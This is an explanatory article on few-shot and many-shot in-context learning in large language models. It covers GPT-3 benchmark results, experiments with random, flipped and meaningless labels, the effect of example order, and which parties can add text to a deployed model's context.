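# Few-shot in-context learning in large language models, and how it lets users adapt deployed models

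## What in-context learning is and who can use it

In-context learning is the ability of a large language model to do a task better because of what its input contains, without any change to the model. Large language models, which run products such as ChatGPT and Claude, are neural networks that predict the next piece of text. A user who wants to sort customer messages in a particular way can paste in a few labeled messages, add a new one, and get back a label for it. Each labeled message is a demonstration, which is an input paired with its output. Researchers call this use zero-shot when the input contains no demonstrations, few-shot when it contains a handful, and many-shot when it contains hundreds or thousands.

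*Nested Learning* (2025) traces the term "in-context learning" to the 2020 paper on OpenAI's GPT-3, where it covered written instructions as well as examples. *Nested Learning* also notes that later theoretical work narrowed the term to one network design. The broad sense fits current use better, since people now give models manuals, code and old correspondence along with examples. Examples are the easiest of these to study because an experimenter can change them one at a time.

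### From a context to the next word

The context is all the text the model can see when it answers: instructions, examples, documents and earlier turns of the conversation. Software first cuts this text into tokens. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public statement of how its models should behave, describes a token as an atomic unit such as a word or a piece of a word. The network turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In each layer the list at one position takes in information from the lists at earlier positions, so that at the top of the stack the list at the last position can reflect the whole context. From that last list the network computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities:

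p(token i | context) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The software picks a token, usually a probable one, adds it to the end of the context and runs the network again. It repeats this cycle many times to produce a long answer. Reasoning models run the same cycle, but developers train them to write out intermediate steps before they answer. These steps become part of the context, and the model uses them to produce the final answer.

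The weights are the numbers that determine what each layer does to the lists. The largest GPT-3 model has 175 billion of them. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the network predicts the next token across a very large collection of text. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly so that the network would have given a higher probability to the token that came next. Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples chosen for a purpose, also changes the weights, but ordinary use of the model does not.

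The context window is the limit on how much text a model can take in at once. *Context windows*, a documentation page from Claude's maker, Anthropic, compares it to "working memory", as distinct from the data a model trained on. Everything counts toward the limit, including attached documents, search results and the answer the model is writing. Most of Anthropic's current models have a window of one million tokens. According to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*, 200,000 tokens come to about 500 pages, so a million would be about 2,500. When few-shot learning got its name, only a handful of examples fitted in the window, but a user can now supply a textbook. However, Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall fall as the context grows.

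### Four demonstrations of an invented rule

Suppose a repair shop sorts its messages under two labels that it has made up, "mib" and "tol". An employee gives the model four sorted messages and one new one, with no explanation of the rule:

- The kettle broke on Monday. → mib
- The kettle broke and the handle fell off. → tol
- On Friday the lamp came, and it is lovely. → mib
- The lamp is lovely. → tol
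- The toaster arrived late last Sunday. →

The correct continuation is "mib", because the rule is that a message gets "mib" if it names a day of the week. Kettles and lamps appear under both labels, as do complaints and praise, so neither the product nor the tone determines the label.

Here θ stands for the weights, x for a message and y for its label. If the employee had sent only the toaster message, the model would have computed p_θ(y | x₅) and given "mib" almost no probability, since nothing in ordinary English makes that syllable likely after a sentence about a toaster. With the demonstrations included, it computes p_θ(y | x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, x₃, y₃, x₄, y₄, x₅). The lists of numbers at the last position now contain information from the earlier lines. Both labels have appeared after an arrow, so both scores rise. If the layers have also detected what separates the two groups, "mib" scores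 higher than "tol".

The exchange does not change the weights θ. The two cases differ only in the input and in the intermediate numbers that the network computes afresh from it each time. Fine-tuning on the same four messages would instead calculate a small change to the weights that makes the right labels more probable, and save the result as a new set, θ′. If the training succeeded, the new model would sort messages without demonstrations in its input, for everyone who used that copy.

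The four demonstrations fit "contains the word *on*" and "names a day" equally well, but the two rules give different answers for the toaster example. The answer "mib" matches only one of them, and since the demonstrations do not favour either, the model's preference must come from its training. The employee could remove the ambiguity with a fifth line, such as "The lamp is on the table. → tol". The effect of demonstrations always depends partly on what the model has already learned, and most of the scientific argument about in-context learning concerns how much each contributes.

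### Recognising a task and learning one

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, introduced the names researchers still use for the two ways demonstrations might help a model. In task recognition, the model uses the demonstrations to identify a task it could already do, while in task learning it uses them to learn a rule it did not have.

They define recognition by what it can do without. A model that only recognises a task needs to see what the inputs look like and what the labels look like, but not which label goes with which input:

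p_θ(y | x_new, {xᵢ, yᵢ}) = p_θ(y | x_new, {xᵢ}, {yᵢ})

A model can make the same prediction from a prompt's example inputs and labels even when they are no longer paired. For example, a prompt might contain film reviews, each followed by the word "positive" or "negative". Pretraining text contains a lot of similar material, so the model can identify the task as judging the reviewer's opinion, and can still do it if some of the labels are wrong. *Unveiling In-Context Learning* (2024) uses a smaller example. Its prompt pairs the word "Germany" with the label "Berlin", then gives "Japan" with the label left blank, to test whether "Berlin" brings up the word "capital" inside the model. This prompt doesn't teach the model geography. Stanford AI Lab describes in-context learning as "locating" something the model has already learned.

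The repair shop's rule is different because a model can learn it only from how the messages and labels are paired. If the labels were shuffled among the four messages, no model could recover what "mib" means. Pan and colleagues used this contrast to design their tests. They assigned labels at random to leave models with recognition alone, and replaced meaningful labels with arbitrary symbols so that models had to learn the mapping from the pairs.

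What it means for users to teach a model something new depends on whether the model learns a task from demonstrations or only recognizes one it already knows. If models could only recognize tasks, demonstrations could still bring out abilities the developer had not noticed, which matters, but all of those abilities would have existed when training ended, and a sufficiently thorough tester could in principle have found them. When a model learns a task from demonstrations, what it can do depends partly on what a user knows and chooses to write down, which no one can list in advance.

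Real cases tend to fall between the two. The model has not seen the label "mib" before, but it already knows what a weekday is. Pan and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations section that a large model that handles arbitrary symbols may be mapping them back onto concepts from pretraining, which could be called an advanced form of recognition. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) treats the harder case of a task that pretraining never contained. It argues that a model cannot select such a task from those it already has, but may be able to assemble it from familiar parts. That seems the right way to think about most of what a user would want to teach. A company's procedure for handling returns is new to the model, even though each step is familiar. If the model can follow the procedure from a description or a few cases, it has gained an ability it did not show before, whatever the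 process is called.

There is some evidence that the two abilities are distinct. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, measured both at successive points in pretraining and found that they compete, and that stronger competition went with worse in-context learning overall. *CL-bench* (2026), a benchmark from Tencent and Fudan University, makes a further distinction between learning simple patterns from demonstrations and reasoning with new knowledge learned from a long document. It describes the second as much closer to what real work demands.

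### Who can write into the context

Users don't need access to a model's weights for in-context learning. According to *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), they also don't need large-scale data collection, expensive computing for fine-tuning, or specialised know-how. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) write that a person can do it from a smartphone, on a model that runs in a company's data centre. They also caution that results depend heavily on a prompt's wording and examples. Users can therefore start without machine learning skills, but may need practice to get good results.

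At least four parties can give text to a deployed model (one released for use). The business that builds on the model is one of them. OpenAI calls this business the "developer", while Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Claude should behave, calls it the "operator".

| Who writes | How the text reaches the context | What the writer needs |
|---|---|---|
| The company that trained the model | Messages that users often cannot see | Control of the service |
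| A business that builds on the model | Standing instructions and examples, sent with each request | A paid account, acceptance of the usage rules, some ordinary programming |
| A user | Typing, pasting or uploading | A phone or computer |
| The author of a document, email or web page | The user shares it, or the model's search tool fetches it | Nothing, beyond the model reading the page |

OpenAI lets businesses send any sequence of messages, including "assistant" messages that the model never wrote. A business can use these to present its demonstrations as earlier exchanges in which the model appears to have given the desired answer. People who download a model's weights and run it themselves have even more freedom, since they control the whole context. Their computer has to be able to run the model but doesn't have to be able to train it.

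OpenAI and Anthropic both rank the people and sources that supply text to a model. OpenAI puts its own rules first, then the business's instructions, then the user's. Text from tools or quotations has no authority unless someone ranked higher grants it. Anthropic likewise wants Claude to treat instructions inside a shared email or a search result as information rather than commands. The companies aim to train their models to follow these rankings, and OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully reflect its specification. The rankings also concern commands, whereas worked examples can affect an answer without containing any. If a model fetches a manual with ten worked examples, it computes its answer from them just as it does from the user's own examples.

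### What lasts after the conversation

When a conversation ends, the model keeps none of it. Van Duijn and colleagues describe the model as a function that maps a prompt to an answer and retains nothing between calls. Even within a single chat, the model seems to remember earlier turns only because the software resends them with each new message. If the repair shop's employee opens a new conversation the next morning, they will have to show the model what "mib" means again.

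Demonstrations given early in a long conversation may be removed or summarised before it ends. When a ChatGPT conversation outgrows the model's context window, the software shortens it, prioritising the newest and most relevant parts, and OpenAI notes that the user may not know which parts are still available to the model. Anthropic offers businesses a service that replaces the older parts of a long conversation with a summary.

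Only stored text lasts beyond a conversation. A memory feature saves notes from one conversation and adds them to the context of the next, and a business can attach the same examples to every request. Users and businesses can also keep skill files, which are reusable instructions, sometimes with examples or code, that software loads for a particular kind of task. None of these methods changes the model's weights. Because the skill is in the file, its owner can edit it, delete it or send it to a stranger, who can use it with the same model or try it with another.

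### Kinds of evidence

Researchers use different kinds of evidence to study how much people can add to a model through its context. Benchmark scores with and without demonstrations measure how much examples help, but not why. To find out why, researchers scramble or relabel the examples and see which changes hurt performance. Tests on invented tasks and rare languages come closest to separating learning from recall, provided the material was absent from pretraining. Researchers know exactly what is in the training data of small models they train from scratch, so these models, together with mathematical theory, can establish what a network of this type is able to learn from its context. Only inspecting a large model's internals can show whether it works the same way. Comparisons with fine-tuning test whether examples in the context can replace further training. Records of deployed systems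 show what people actually put into the context, which laboratory results cannot show.

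## Benchmark scores with and without examples

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with known answers. Researchers can measure in-context learning by giving a model the same questions with and without demonstrations in the context and comparing the scores. Only the demonstrations differ, so they account for any difference in scores beyond chance. In 2020 that difference was often large. It has since shrunk to almost nothing for strong models on mathematics problems, but smaller models still gain from hundreds of examples on other tasks.

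### GPT-3 with no examples, one, and dozens

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained eight models of nearly the same design, from 125 million weights up to the 175 billion of GPT-3, each on 300 billion tokens. They tested each model zero-shot, with only a written instruction; one-shot, with one example; and few-shot, with as many examples as fit in the 2,048-token window, typically 10 to 100. They drew these examples at random from the benchmark's training questions.

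On multiple-choice tests the models did not have to write anything. Brown and colleagues computed how probable each option was as a continuation of the prompt and counted the most probable one as the model's choice. For most tests they averaged over the tokens in an option, so that long options did not lose merely by being long. For a few tests they divided by how probable the option was without the question:

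score(option) = p(option | demonstrations, question) / p(option | "Answer:")

The division corrects for options that are likely in any context because they are common phrases.

GPT-3's results, in per cent correct, varied widely between tasks:

| Task | No demonstrations | One | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| WebQuestions (general knowledge) | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 |
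| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 51.4 | 53.2 | 51.5 |
| Removing symbols inserted in a word | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 |
| Restoring a word spelled backwards | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Examples nearly tripled GPT-3's score on WebQuestions, although the model had no documents to look facts up in. The examples answered other questions, so they could rarely have supplied the fact that a new question asked for. Most of those facts must already have been in the weights, and the examples helped the model produce them in a form that counted as correct. Brown and colleagues suggest that the questions, or the style of their answers, were unlike the text GPT-3 had trained on. On TriviaQA, where the model did well without examples, adding them raised the score by only seven points.

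LAMBADA has a similar difficulty. The right answer is always the last word of the passage, but the passage alone doesn't indicate this, so a model may rate a longer continuation as more likely. Several fill-in-the-blank examples showed GPT-3 that the answer had to be one word, but with only one example it scored lower than with none.

The word puzzles are better evidence of learning. Brown and colleagues took 10,000 common words and put a random space or punctuation mark between the letters, so that "succession" became "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n", and asked for the original. Because GPT-3 could rarely do this without examples, and such puzzles are unlikely to occur in ordinary text, the researchers inferred that the model appeared to learn the task from its context, though they could not confirm it. The inference is reasonable, but the WebQuestions result weakens it by showing that a model can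 score low without examples on a task it can already do. Examples also did not help GPT-3 with words spelled backwards, which look no harder to a human reader.

Larger models gained more from examples. Averaged over 42 benchmarks, zero-shot scores rose steadily with model size, and few-shot scores rose faster. On LAMBADA, the fill-in-the-blank format lowered the smallest model's score by almost 20 points and raised GPT-3's by ten. Brown and colleagues warn that the 42-benchmark average is not a rigorous measure, and they suggest only tentatively that larger models are better at learning from context. Task recognition alone could also explain the faster rise in few-shot scores, because larger models have learned more tasks in pretraining that examples can help them recognize.

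### Hundreds and thousands of examples

Longer context windows let researchers test whether the gains continued with more examples. In *AdapShot* (2026), Ou, Guo and colleagues credit Agarwal and colleagues' *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024) as the first systematic study of many-shot learning. Agarwal's team found substantial improvements from hundreds of demonstrations. They also tried ways to avoid needing people to write the answers, including filling the context with problems without solutions.

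Giving the model problems without solutions still improved its performance substantially. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) highlights this result because it does not fit the usual account, in which the model infers a rule from inputs paired with outputs. For a common task, seeing many problems may be enough for the model to recognise the kind of task. The paper leaves open the possibility that the method could also work on a task missing from pretraining, if everything else the model has seen narrows down what the task could be. Either way, a score that rises with the number of examples does not show that the model is learning from the answers.

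In later work reviewed by Ou and colleagues, performance kept improving with more examples, particularly on tasks with many possible labels. This is expected, because ten examples cannot cover fifty labels. The order of the examples also mattered less when there were many.

Other tasks stopped benefiting from more examples early. *Can Long-Context Language Models Subsume Retrieval, RAG, SQL, and More?* (2024) tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro with growing sets of examples. Accuracy rose at every step on a dialogue task, on questions about dates and on spotting translation errors. It did not rise on two tasks that depend more on reasoning: tracking seven objects as people swap them, and working out who is telling the truth from a chain of statements. The paper suggests that complicated tasks reach a limit sooner. A solved object-swapping problem shows what an answer looks like, but the model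 still has to follow every swap in the new problem.

### Mathematics problems and stronger models

For several years, researchers improved models' mathematics scores by giving them examples that showed each step of the solution. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (June 2025), Cheng, Pan and colleagues tested whether this still helped newer models. They used GSM8K, which has 1,319 grade-school word problems, and MATH, which has 5,000 problems from high-school competitions. They tested openly available models, including the Qwen2.5 series from 0.5 to 72 billion weights and the Llama 3 series from 1 to 70 billion. They told the models to reason step by step in every prompt, so the zero-shot runs included reasoning too.

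On GSM8K, Cheng and colleagues found that zero-shot prompts scored highest once the scoring software read each model's final answer from the marked box that the instructions asked for. Common scoring software instead took the last number in the response as the answer, so it marked some correct solutions wrong. Models that had seen worked examples copied their layout, and the software read their answers correctly, which at first made the examples seem to help.

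Another test kept the original scoring but blanked out parts of the examples. Scores fell as more text was removed, but the closing phrase "So the answer is" still helped when the rest of the question and solution was gone. Blanking that phrase too brought scores back down to the faulty zero-shot level. Most of the apparent benefit had come from showing the model how to format its answer.

With the scoring corrected, the team tried seven ways of choosing eight examples, including random choice. Most did no better than zero-shot prompting. Varying the number of examples rarely helped, and when it did, the gain was about 0.2 points. Solutions written by stronger models worked better as examples than the traditional ones. In a few settings they also beat zero-shot prompting, as when Qwen2.5-72B received six of them on MATH. But the strong models being tested often did just as well when the researchers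 replaced half of the text in the examples with "XXX".

Adding examples to a prompt can change which problems a model gets right while barely changing how many. Cheng and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B made 183 errors on GSM8K without examples and 182 with eight, but it missed only 91 of the problems both times. Small changes to a prompt can have this effect whatever they contain, so the result does not show that the model learned anything, only that the examples affected its answers. That still complicates the paper's conclusion that strong models tend to ignore the examples.

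Weaker and older models, including Llama 2 7B and the 1-billion-weight version of Llama 3.2, still scored higher with examples. The researchers think newer models have trained on so many worked solutions that they no longer need examples in the prompt. The comparison between old and new models supports this, but the researchers tested only mathematics and did not examine the models' training data.

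Developers now measure some abilities with examples and others without. Yandex's report on its model, *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (November 2026), uses five demonstrations for most scores on knowledge and school subjects. It compares base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants, and the demonstrations show them what form of answer the test requires. For problems that need long reasoning, the report also gives zero-shot scores.

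Scores from such reports are hard to compare. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the Yandex model solved 50.5% of problems with one demonstration and 60.4% with none. A competing model from the Nemotron series solved 50.4% with one demonstration and 34.7% with none. Yandex used different settings for choosing tokens with and without the demonstration, so the differences in score don't measure the demonstration's effect.

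### Two reasons for a small gain

Examples may add little because the model can already do the task. The most a model can gain from examples is the difference between its score without them and 100%. GPT-3 could gain 59 points at removing symbols because it scored only 8% without examples. A model that scores 95% without examples can gain at most five points, even if it would have learned the task well from examples. A shrinking gain on an old benchmark is therefore no evidence that newer models are worse at learning from context, since they may have learned during training what earlier models had to learn from the prompt.

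Examples can also fail to help because the model lacks the competence and the examples do not supply it. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, seem to have found such a case with OpenAI's GPT-5. They gave the model a research goal and descriptions of two methods, with the results removed, and asked which method had scored better. They asked about each of 869 pairs in both orders and counted a pair as correct only if the model chose the right method both times, so random guessing would score 25%.

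The researchers then added three solved comparisons to the prompt, one easy, one medium and one hard, and used the same three throughout. GPT-5 can spend more or less effort on reasoning before it answers, and they tested three levels:

| Reasoning effort | No examples | Three examples | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 57.65% | 57.89% | +0.24 |
| Medium | 59.61% | 59.03% | −0.58 |
| High | 61.10% | 60.41% | −0.69 |

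These changes amount to two more pairs correct at low effort, five fewer at medium effort, and six fewer at high effort. A score near 60% on 869 pairs has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the changes are too small to show whether the examples helped or hurt. Extra reasoning made more difference. Without examples, moving from low to high effort added 3.45 points.

GPT-5 had plenty of room to improve, since a far smaller model reached 77.1% after fine-tuning on thousands of such pairs. Mule and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 lacked the ability to judge which methods tend to succeed, and that a few demonstrations could not provide it. The first claim is convincing. The second holds for three examples, but three comparisons drawn from hundreds of different benchmarks contain very little of the pattern a model would need. The test does not show what three hundred examples would do, so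 it gives someone checking a model before release little evidence of what a user could achieve with a longer prompt.

### When more examples hurt

Adding examples can also lower a score. Ou and colleagues tested several small open models with up to 1,024 demonstrations. For Qwen2.5-7B, the percentage of answers that exactly matched the expected text was:

| Task | 0 | 8 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
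| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 20.3 | 54.1 | 78.0 | 76.8 | 66.7 |
| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 16.9 | 48.4 | 48.8 | 54.2 | 55.0 |
| MathQA (mathematics problems) | 1.2 | 35.0 | 48.3 | 23.2 | out of memory |
| GSM8K (mathematics problems) | 45.6 | 30.5 | 45.0 | 58.1 | out of memory |

On MathQA, doubling the examples from 256 to 512 cut the score by more than half. On GSM8K, eight examples made the model worse, and it needed 512 to do clearly better than with none. The best number of examples depended on both the task and the model. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 76% to 73% on OpenBookQA, a science test, between 256 and 512 examples. On CoLA, it scored between 50% and 60% with almost any number of examples.

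Guessing between QNLI's two labels would get about half the questions right, but Qwen2.5-7B got only a fifth right without examples. It was probably giving many answers in the wrong words, which exact matching counts as errors. The first eight examples may have done little more than show it which labels to use. Wording alone is less likely to explain the further rise from 54% to 78%, and it does not readily explain the fall after that.

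Ou and colleagues suggest that a large set of examples can exceed what a model can make sense of, or bring in irrelevant material. Their remedy, AdapShot, chooses a number for each question. It ranks the stored examples by relevance and adds them in batches. After each batch it asks the model whether it is confident enough to answer, and computes the entropy of the reply:

H = −[p(Yes) log p(Yes) + p(No) log p(No)]

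H is small when the model puts nearly all its probability on one of the two words, and the method then stops adding examples. H is also small when that word is "No", so it measures how strongly the model favors one word over the other, not how confident the model is of answering correctly.

With AdapShot, Qwen2.5-7B reached 82.5% on QNLI and 52.4% on MathQA, higher than with any fixed number of examples tested. Llama 3.2 3B scored lower on QNLI with AdapShot (51.2%) than with a fixed 512 examples (57.9%). Because AdapShot selects relevant examples as well as limiting their number, its gains do not show how much of the harm came from the number of examples alone.

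In *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026) tested five open models, none larger than 9 billion weights, on whether one sentence follows from another. A few examples that represented each label did as well as larger sets or better, though the effect varied with the model and the test. With only one example, its label changed the results for most models, and an example in which the second sentence did follow from the first worked best. The researchers compared the probabilities that each model assigned to the possible labels instead of matching its written answer, so wrongly worded answers could not lower the scores.

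### Video models

In *Video models are in-context learners* (November 2026), Hochlehnert, Wiedemer and colleagues reported that two commercial video-generation models, Google's Gemini Omni 1.1 and Seedance 2.5, also improved when given demonstrations, without any change to their weights. Each demonstration paired an image or clip with its edited version.

The researchers invented a task that the models were unlikely to have met. It changes the red, green and blue values of every pixel by a fixed rule:

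- new red = 255 − old blue
- new green = old green
- new blue = (old red + 128) mod 256

Every prompt, including the zero-shot ones, described the rule in words. Without an example, Omni 1.1 did about as badly as if it had returned the image unchanged. The team then tried 32 ways of arranging examples and still images in the prompt. Adding one example lowered the error in 31 of them, and going from one example to four lowered it in 28. For video clips, going from one to four lowered the error in only 20 of 32.

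An edited picture shown without its original helped nearly as much as a complete pair. That is a sign of task recognition, because the edited picture alone shows what the output should look like but not the rule for producing it from the original. On other tasks, the error fell more gradually as examples were added, which Hochlehnert and colleagues consider consistent with task learning. Omni 1.1 kept improving on one of these tasks, which used made-up rules for how black and white cells on a grid change from step to step.

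Video models also did worse with too many examples. When they predicted where a ball would roll, their error was lowest with two or three examples and rose with more. Omni 1.1 often mixed elements from several examples into one output. Extra examples may hurt performance partly because, in some arrangements, all the examples share one frame, so each gets fewer pixels as their number grows.

### What the scores leave open

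A benchmark score does not show whether the test questions were in the model's training text. Brown and colleagues tried to remove test questions from GPT-3's training text, but a software bug left some in, and retraining would have cost too much. Instead, they searched for test items that shared a run of 13 words with the training text and scored GPT-3 again on the rest. The search flagged more than half of the items in a quarter of the benchmarks, but most scores barely changed. One exception was the Winograd schemas, a set of pronoun puzzles. The training text contained 132 of them, and GPT-3 scored 2.6 points lower on the unflagged puzzles. The researchers acknowledge that the unflagged items might be easier or harder than the flagged ones, which could hide an effect of memorisation.

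Checking the training data for test questions has become part of building a model. For its tests of school and university subjects, Yandex searched the training data for overlapping questions and answers and deleted what it found. This can rule out memorised answers, but the model may still have practised the same skill on other questions. Brown and colleagues searched GPT-3's training text for 2,000 of their three-digit addition problems and found only 17, so the model had not memorised most of the answers, but it had surely seen a great deal of other addition.

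The scores also cannot show whether an example taught the model a rule or reminded it of one it already knew. Brown and colleagues treat these as the ends of a range, with cases in between such as recognising a familiar task in a new format. They expected GPT-3's position on that range to vary by task, with invented words and scrambled letters closest to real learning and translation clearly dependent on pretraining. Six years later, Hochlehnert and colleagues write that the trend in scores as examples are added cannot distinguish the two without controlled experiments, such as ones that change the labels.

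## Experiments that change the examples

Researchers can find out what a model takes from its demonstrations by changing one property of them at a time while keeping the model and the test question fixed. They might give the demonstrations wrong labels, replace the labels with nonsense words, or reorder the demonstrations. If a change barely affects the answers, the model was not relying much on that property. Early experiments suggested that models hardly used the pairing of inputs with labels. Later ones found that larger models do use it, and sometimes follow it even when it contradicts what the labels ordinarily mean.

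### What each change predicts

Suppose a prompt contains four labeled film reviews and a fifth without a label:

- A warm, funny film. → positive
- The jokes fall flat. → negative
- Superb acting throughout. → positive
- Two hours I will never get back. → negative
- I loved every minute. →

A model that only recognises the task, and so falls back on its pretraining, would answer "positive" here, and so would one that learns the task from the pairs. Altered demonstrations can tell the two apart:

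| Change to the demonstrations | Model that only recognises tasks | Model that learns from the pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | positive | positive |
| Random labels | positive | roughly a guess, since the pairs follow no rule |
| Every label flipped | positive | negative |
| "Foo" for positive, "bar" for negative | foo or bar, at random | foo |
| Every label changed to "negative" | positive | negative |
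| Same pairs, different order | positive | positive |

Real models can both recognise a task and learn it from the examples to some extent, so their accuracy usually falls between the two predictions. The order of the examples should not affect a model that only recognises the task or one that only learns it. When order changes a real model's answer, something other than recognising or learning the task is affecting that answer.

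### Random labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested six models, from 774 million weights to GPT-3's 175 billion. They used 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, though they ran the two largest models on only six of these. Each prompt held 16 demonstrations, with either correct labels or labels drawn at random from the task's label set. Random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 points. The average drop was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

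With two possible labels, a random label is right half the time, so the team also tried prompts in which every label was wrong. For GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, these prompts kept 97% of the benefit of demonstrations on multiple-choice questions. On classification, GPT-J's score fell by nearly 10 points but was still higher than with no demonstrations.

Other changes hurt performance more. Replacing the example inputs with sentences from unrelated text lowered performance by 3 to 16 points in most settings. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points under the usual scoring method. Demonstrations that contained only inputs, or only labels, worked about as well as no demonstrations. Min and colleagues concluded that demonstrations mainly show a model what the inputs look like, which labels are possible and how to format an answer. They wrote that their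 findings suggest models "do not learn new tasks at test time" in the strict sense of learning. If that held generally, users could bring out abilities that a model already had but could not add new ones.

Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, replied that the averages hid large differences between tasks. On a hate-speech dataset, GPT-J's accuracy was about 80 points lower with entirely wrong labels than with correct ones. They fitted a straight line to results from 17 classification datasets:

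accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × (percentage of demonstrations with correct labels)

In their own set-up, the slope β₁ was 0.309, so changing all the labels from correct to wrong would lower performance by about 31 points. For individual datasets, the slope ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815.

Part of the disagreement comes from how the researchers turned probabilities into answers. Direct scoring picks the label that is most probable after the review. Channel scoring picks the label after which the review itself is most probable:

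- direct: choose the y that maximises p(y | demonstrations, x)
- channel: choose the y that maximises p(x | demonstrations, y)

Min and colleagues used both direct and channel scoring, and Yoo and colleagues found that wrong labels mattered less with channel scoring. The choice of tasks also matters. Labels had the least effect on datasets where the models did poorly even with correct labels, and a model that is already guessing has little accuracy to lose. Min and colleagues acknowledge that several of their models, when scored directly, were not significantly better than guessing on many classification datasets. Averaging in those datasets makes labels look less important than they are for tasks a model can do.

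The reply has a weakness too, because in a dataset where most examples share one label, flipping every label also changes which label is most common in the prompt, and that alone can shift a model's answers. Yoo and colleagues checked this by using equal numbers of each label on the unbalanced datasets. The slope fell, but it was still 0.308 for GPT-J and 0.189 for GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion weights. Unbalanced labels therefore explain some of the effect, but a good deal of it remains.

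### Flipped labels in larger models

Flipping the labels in a prompt replaces the rule with its opposite, whereas randomizing them only removes it. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei, Wei and colleagues (2023) flipped a growing share of the labels in prompts with 16 demonstrations per label. They scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the flipped demonstrations would do worse than guessing.

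The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with every label flipped. It would have scored 9.7% if it had reversed every answer it gave with correct labels. Small models barely changed. GPT-3 fell to about the level of guessing but not below it, so the flipped demonstrations had weakened its usual answers without reversing them. Min and colleagues' result therefore held for the models they tested but not for the strongest models available a few months later.

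Size is only part of the explanation. Wei and colleagues class GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, as a "small" model because it behaved like one, and OpenAI had not published the size of text-davinci-002 or all the details of its training. Google's PaLM models allow a cleaner comparison because they share their training data and differ only in size. They showed the same trend, with accuracy falling as low as 31%.

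Fine-tuning on written instructions seems to have made models better at learning a new mapping, but also made them rely more on the usual meaning of familiar words. Flan-PaLM, the version of PaLM with this training, learned meaningless labels better than PaLM did, by 9.6 points for the smallest version. But at every size, it scored no worse than guessing on the correct labels, even when every label in its examples was flipped. Developers give assistants this kind of training, so a user who wants to sort messages in an unusual way may do better to invent a label than to redefine an ordinary word.

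Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, found that when the open LLaMA and Falcon models beat guessing with correct labels, they also usually did significantly worse with flipped ones. The drop shows that these models used the pairing of inputs and labels, but not that they adopted the reversed rule, because a model whose predictions merely became more random would also lose accuracy.

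### Labels with no meaning

When Wei and colleagues replaced labels such as "positive" and "negative" with "foo" and "bar", small models lost much of their accuracy, while large models lost little. Some tasks needed a very large model. On RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM did much better than guessing with 540 billion weights, but no better than guessing with 8 or 62 billion. Models also followed meaningless labels more easily than flipped ones. For text-curie-001, a medium-sized OpenAI model, the difference on film reviews was 74 points.

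Pan and colleagues compared random labels with meaningless labels on 16 classification datasets, using GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models with 350 million to 175 billion weights. For the meaningless labels, they used numbers, letters or symbols and removed any wording that described the task. They also randomly reassigned these labels to the classes for every test question, because models associate even "0" with negative reviews.

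With random labels, accuracy varied little with model size or the number of demonstrations. The smallest GPT-3 model already beat guessing by about 10 points with eight demonstrations. With meaningless labels, small models did poorly regardless of the number of demonstrations, while large models kept improving with more. At 32 demonstrations, the largest models did much better with meaningless labels than with random ones.

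This is good evidence that recognition and learning are separate abilities, since only learning improved with model size and the number of examples. It also helps explain the early result, because most of the experiments by Min and colleagues used 16 demonstrations and models of 13 billion weights or fewer. Increasing model size may not be the only way to improve, however. Wang and colleagues found that the two abilities compete during pretraining, and they combined two small models to outperform one with more than twice as many weights.

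The experiments disagree about GPT-3. Pan and colleagues found that, with 16 demonstrations, the largest version did as well with number labels as with the correct words. Wei and colleagues found that on many tasks the largest version lost more accuracy than smaller versions when "foo" and "bar" replaced the original labels. The two teams used different prompts, labels and sets of tasks, and any of these could explain the disagreement. There is therefore better evidence that larger models generally learn more from the demonstrations than that learning begins at any particular size.

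### The same examples in another order

Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, tried four labeled film reviews in all 24 possible orders. With some orders, models classified more than 85% of new reviews correctly. With others, the same model classified about 50% correctly, which is no better than guessing.

An order of examples that worked well for one model often worked badly for another. One order gave 88.7% accuracy with the 1.5-billion-weight GPT-2 model and 51.6% with the 0.8-billion version. The rankings of orders for the largest GPT-3 and a smaller one had a correlation of only 0.05. Most bad orders failed because they made the model give nearly every review the same label.

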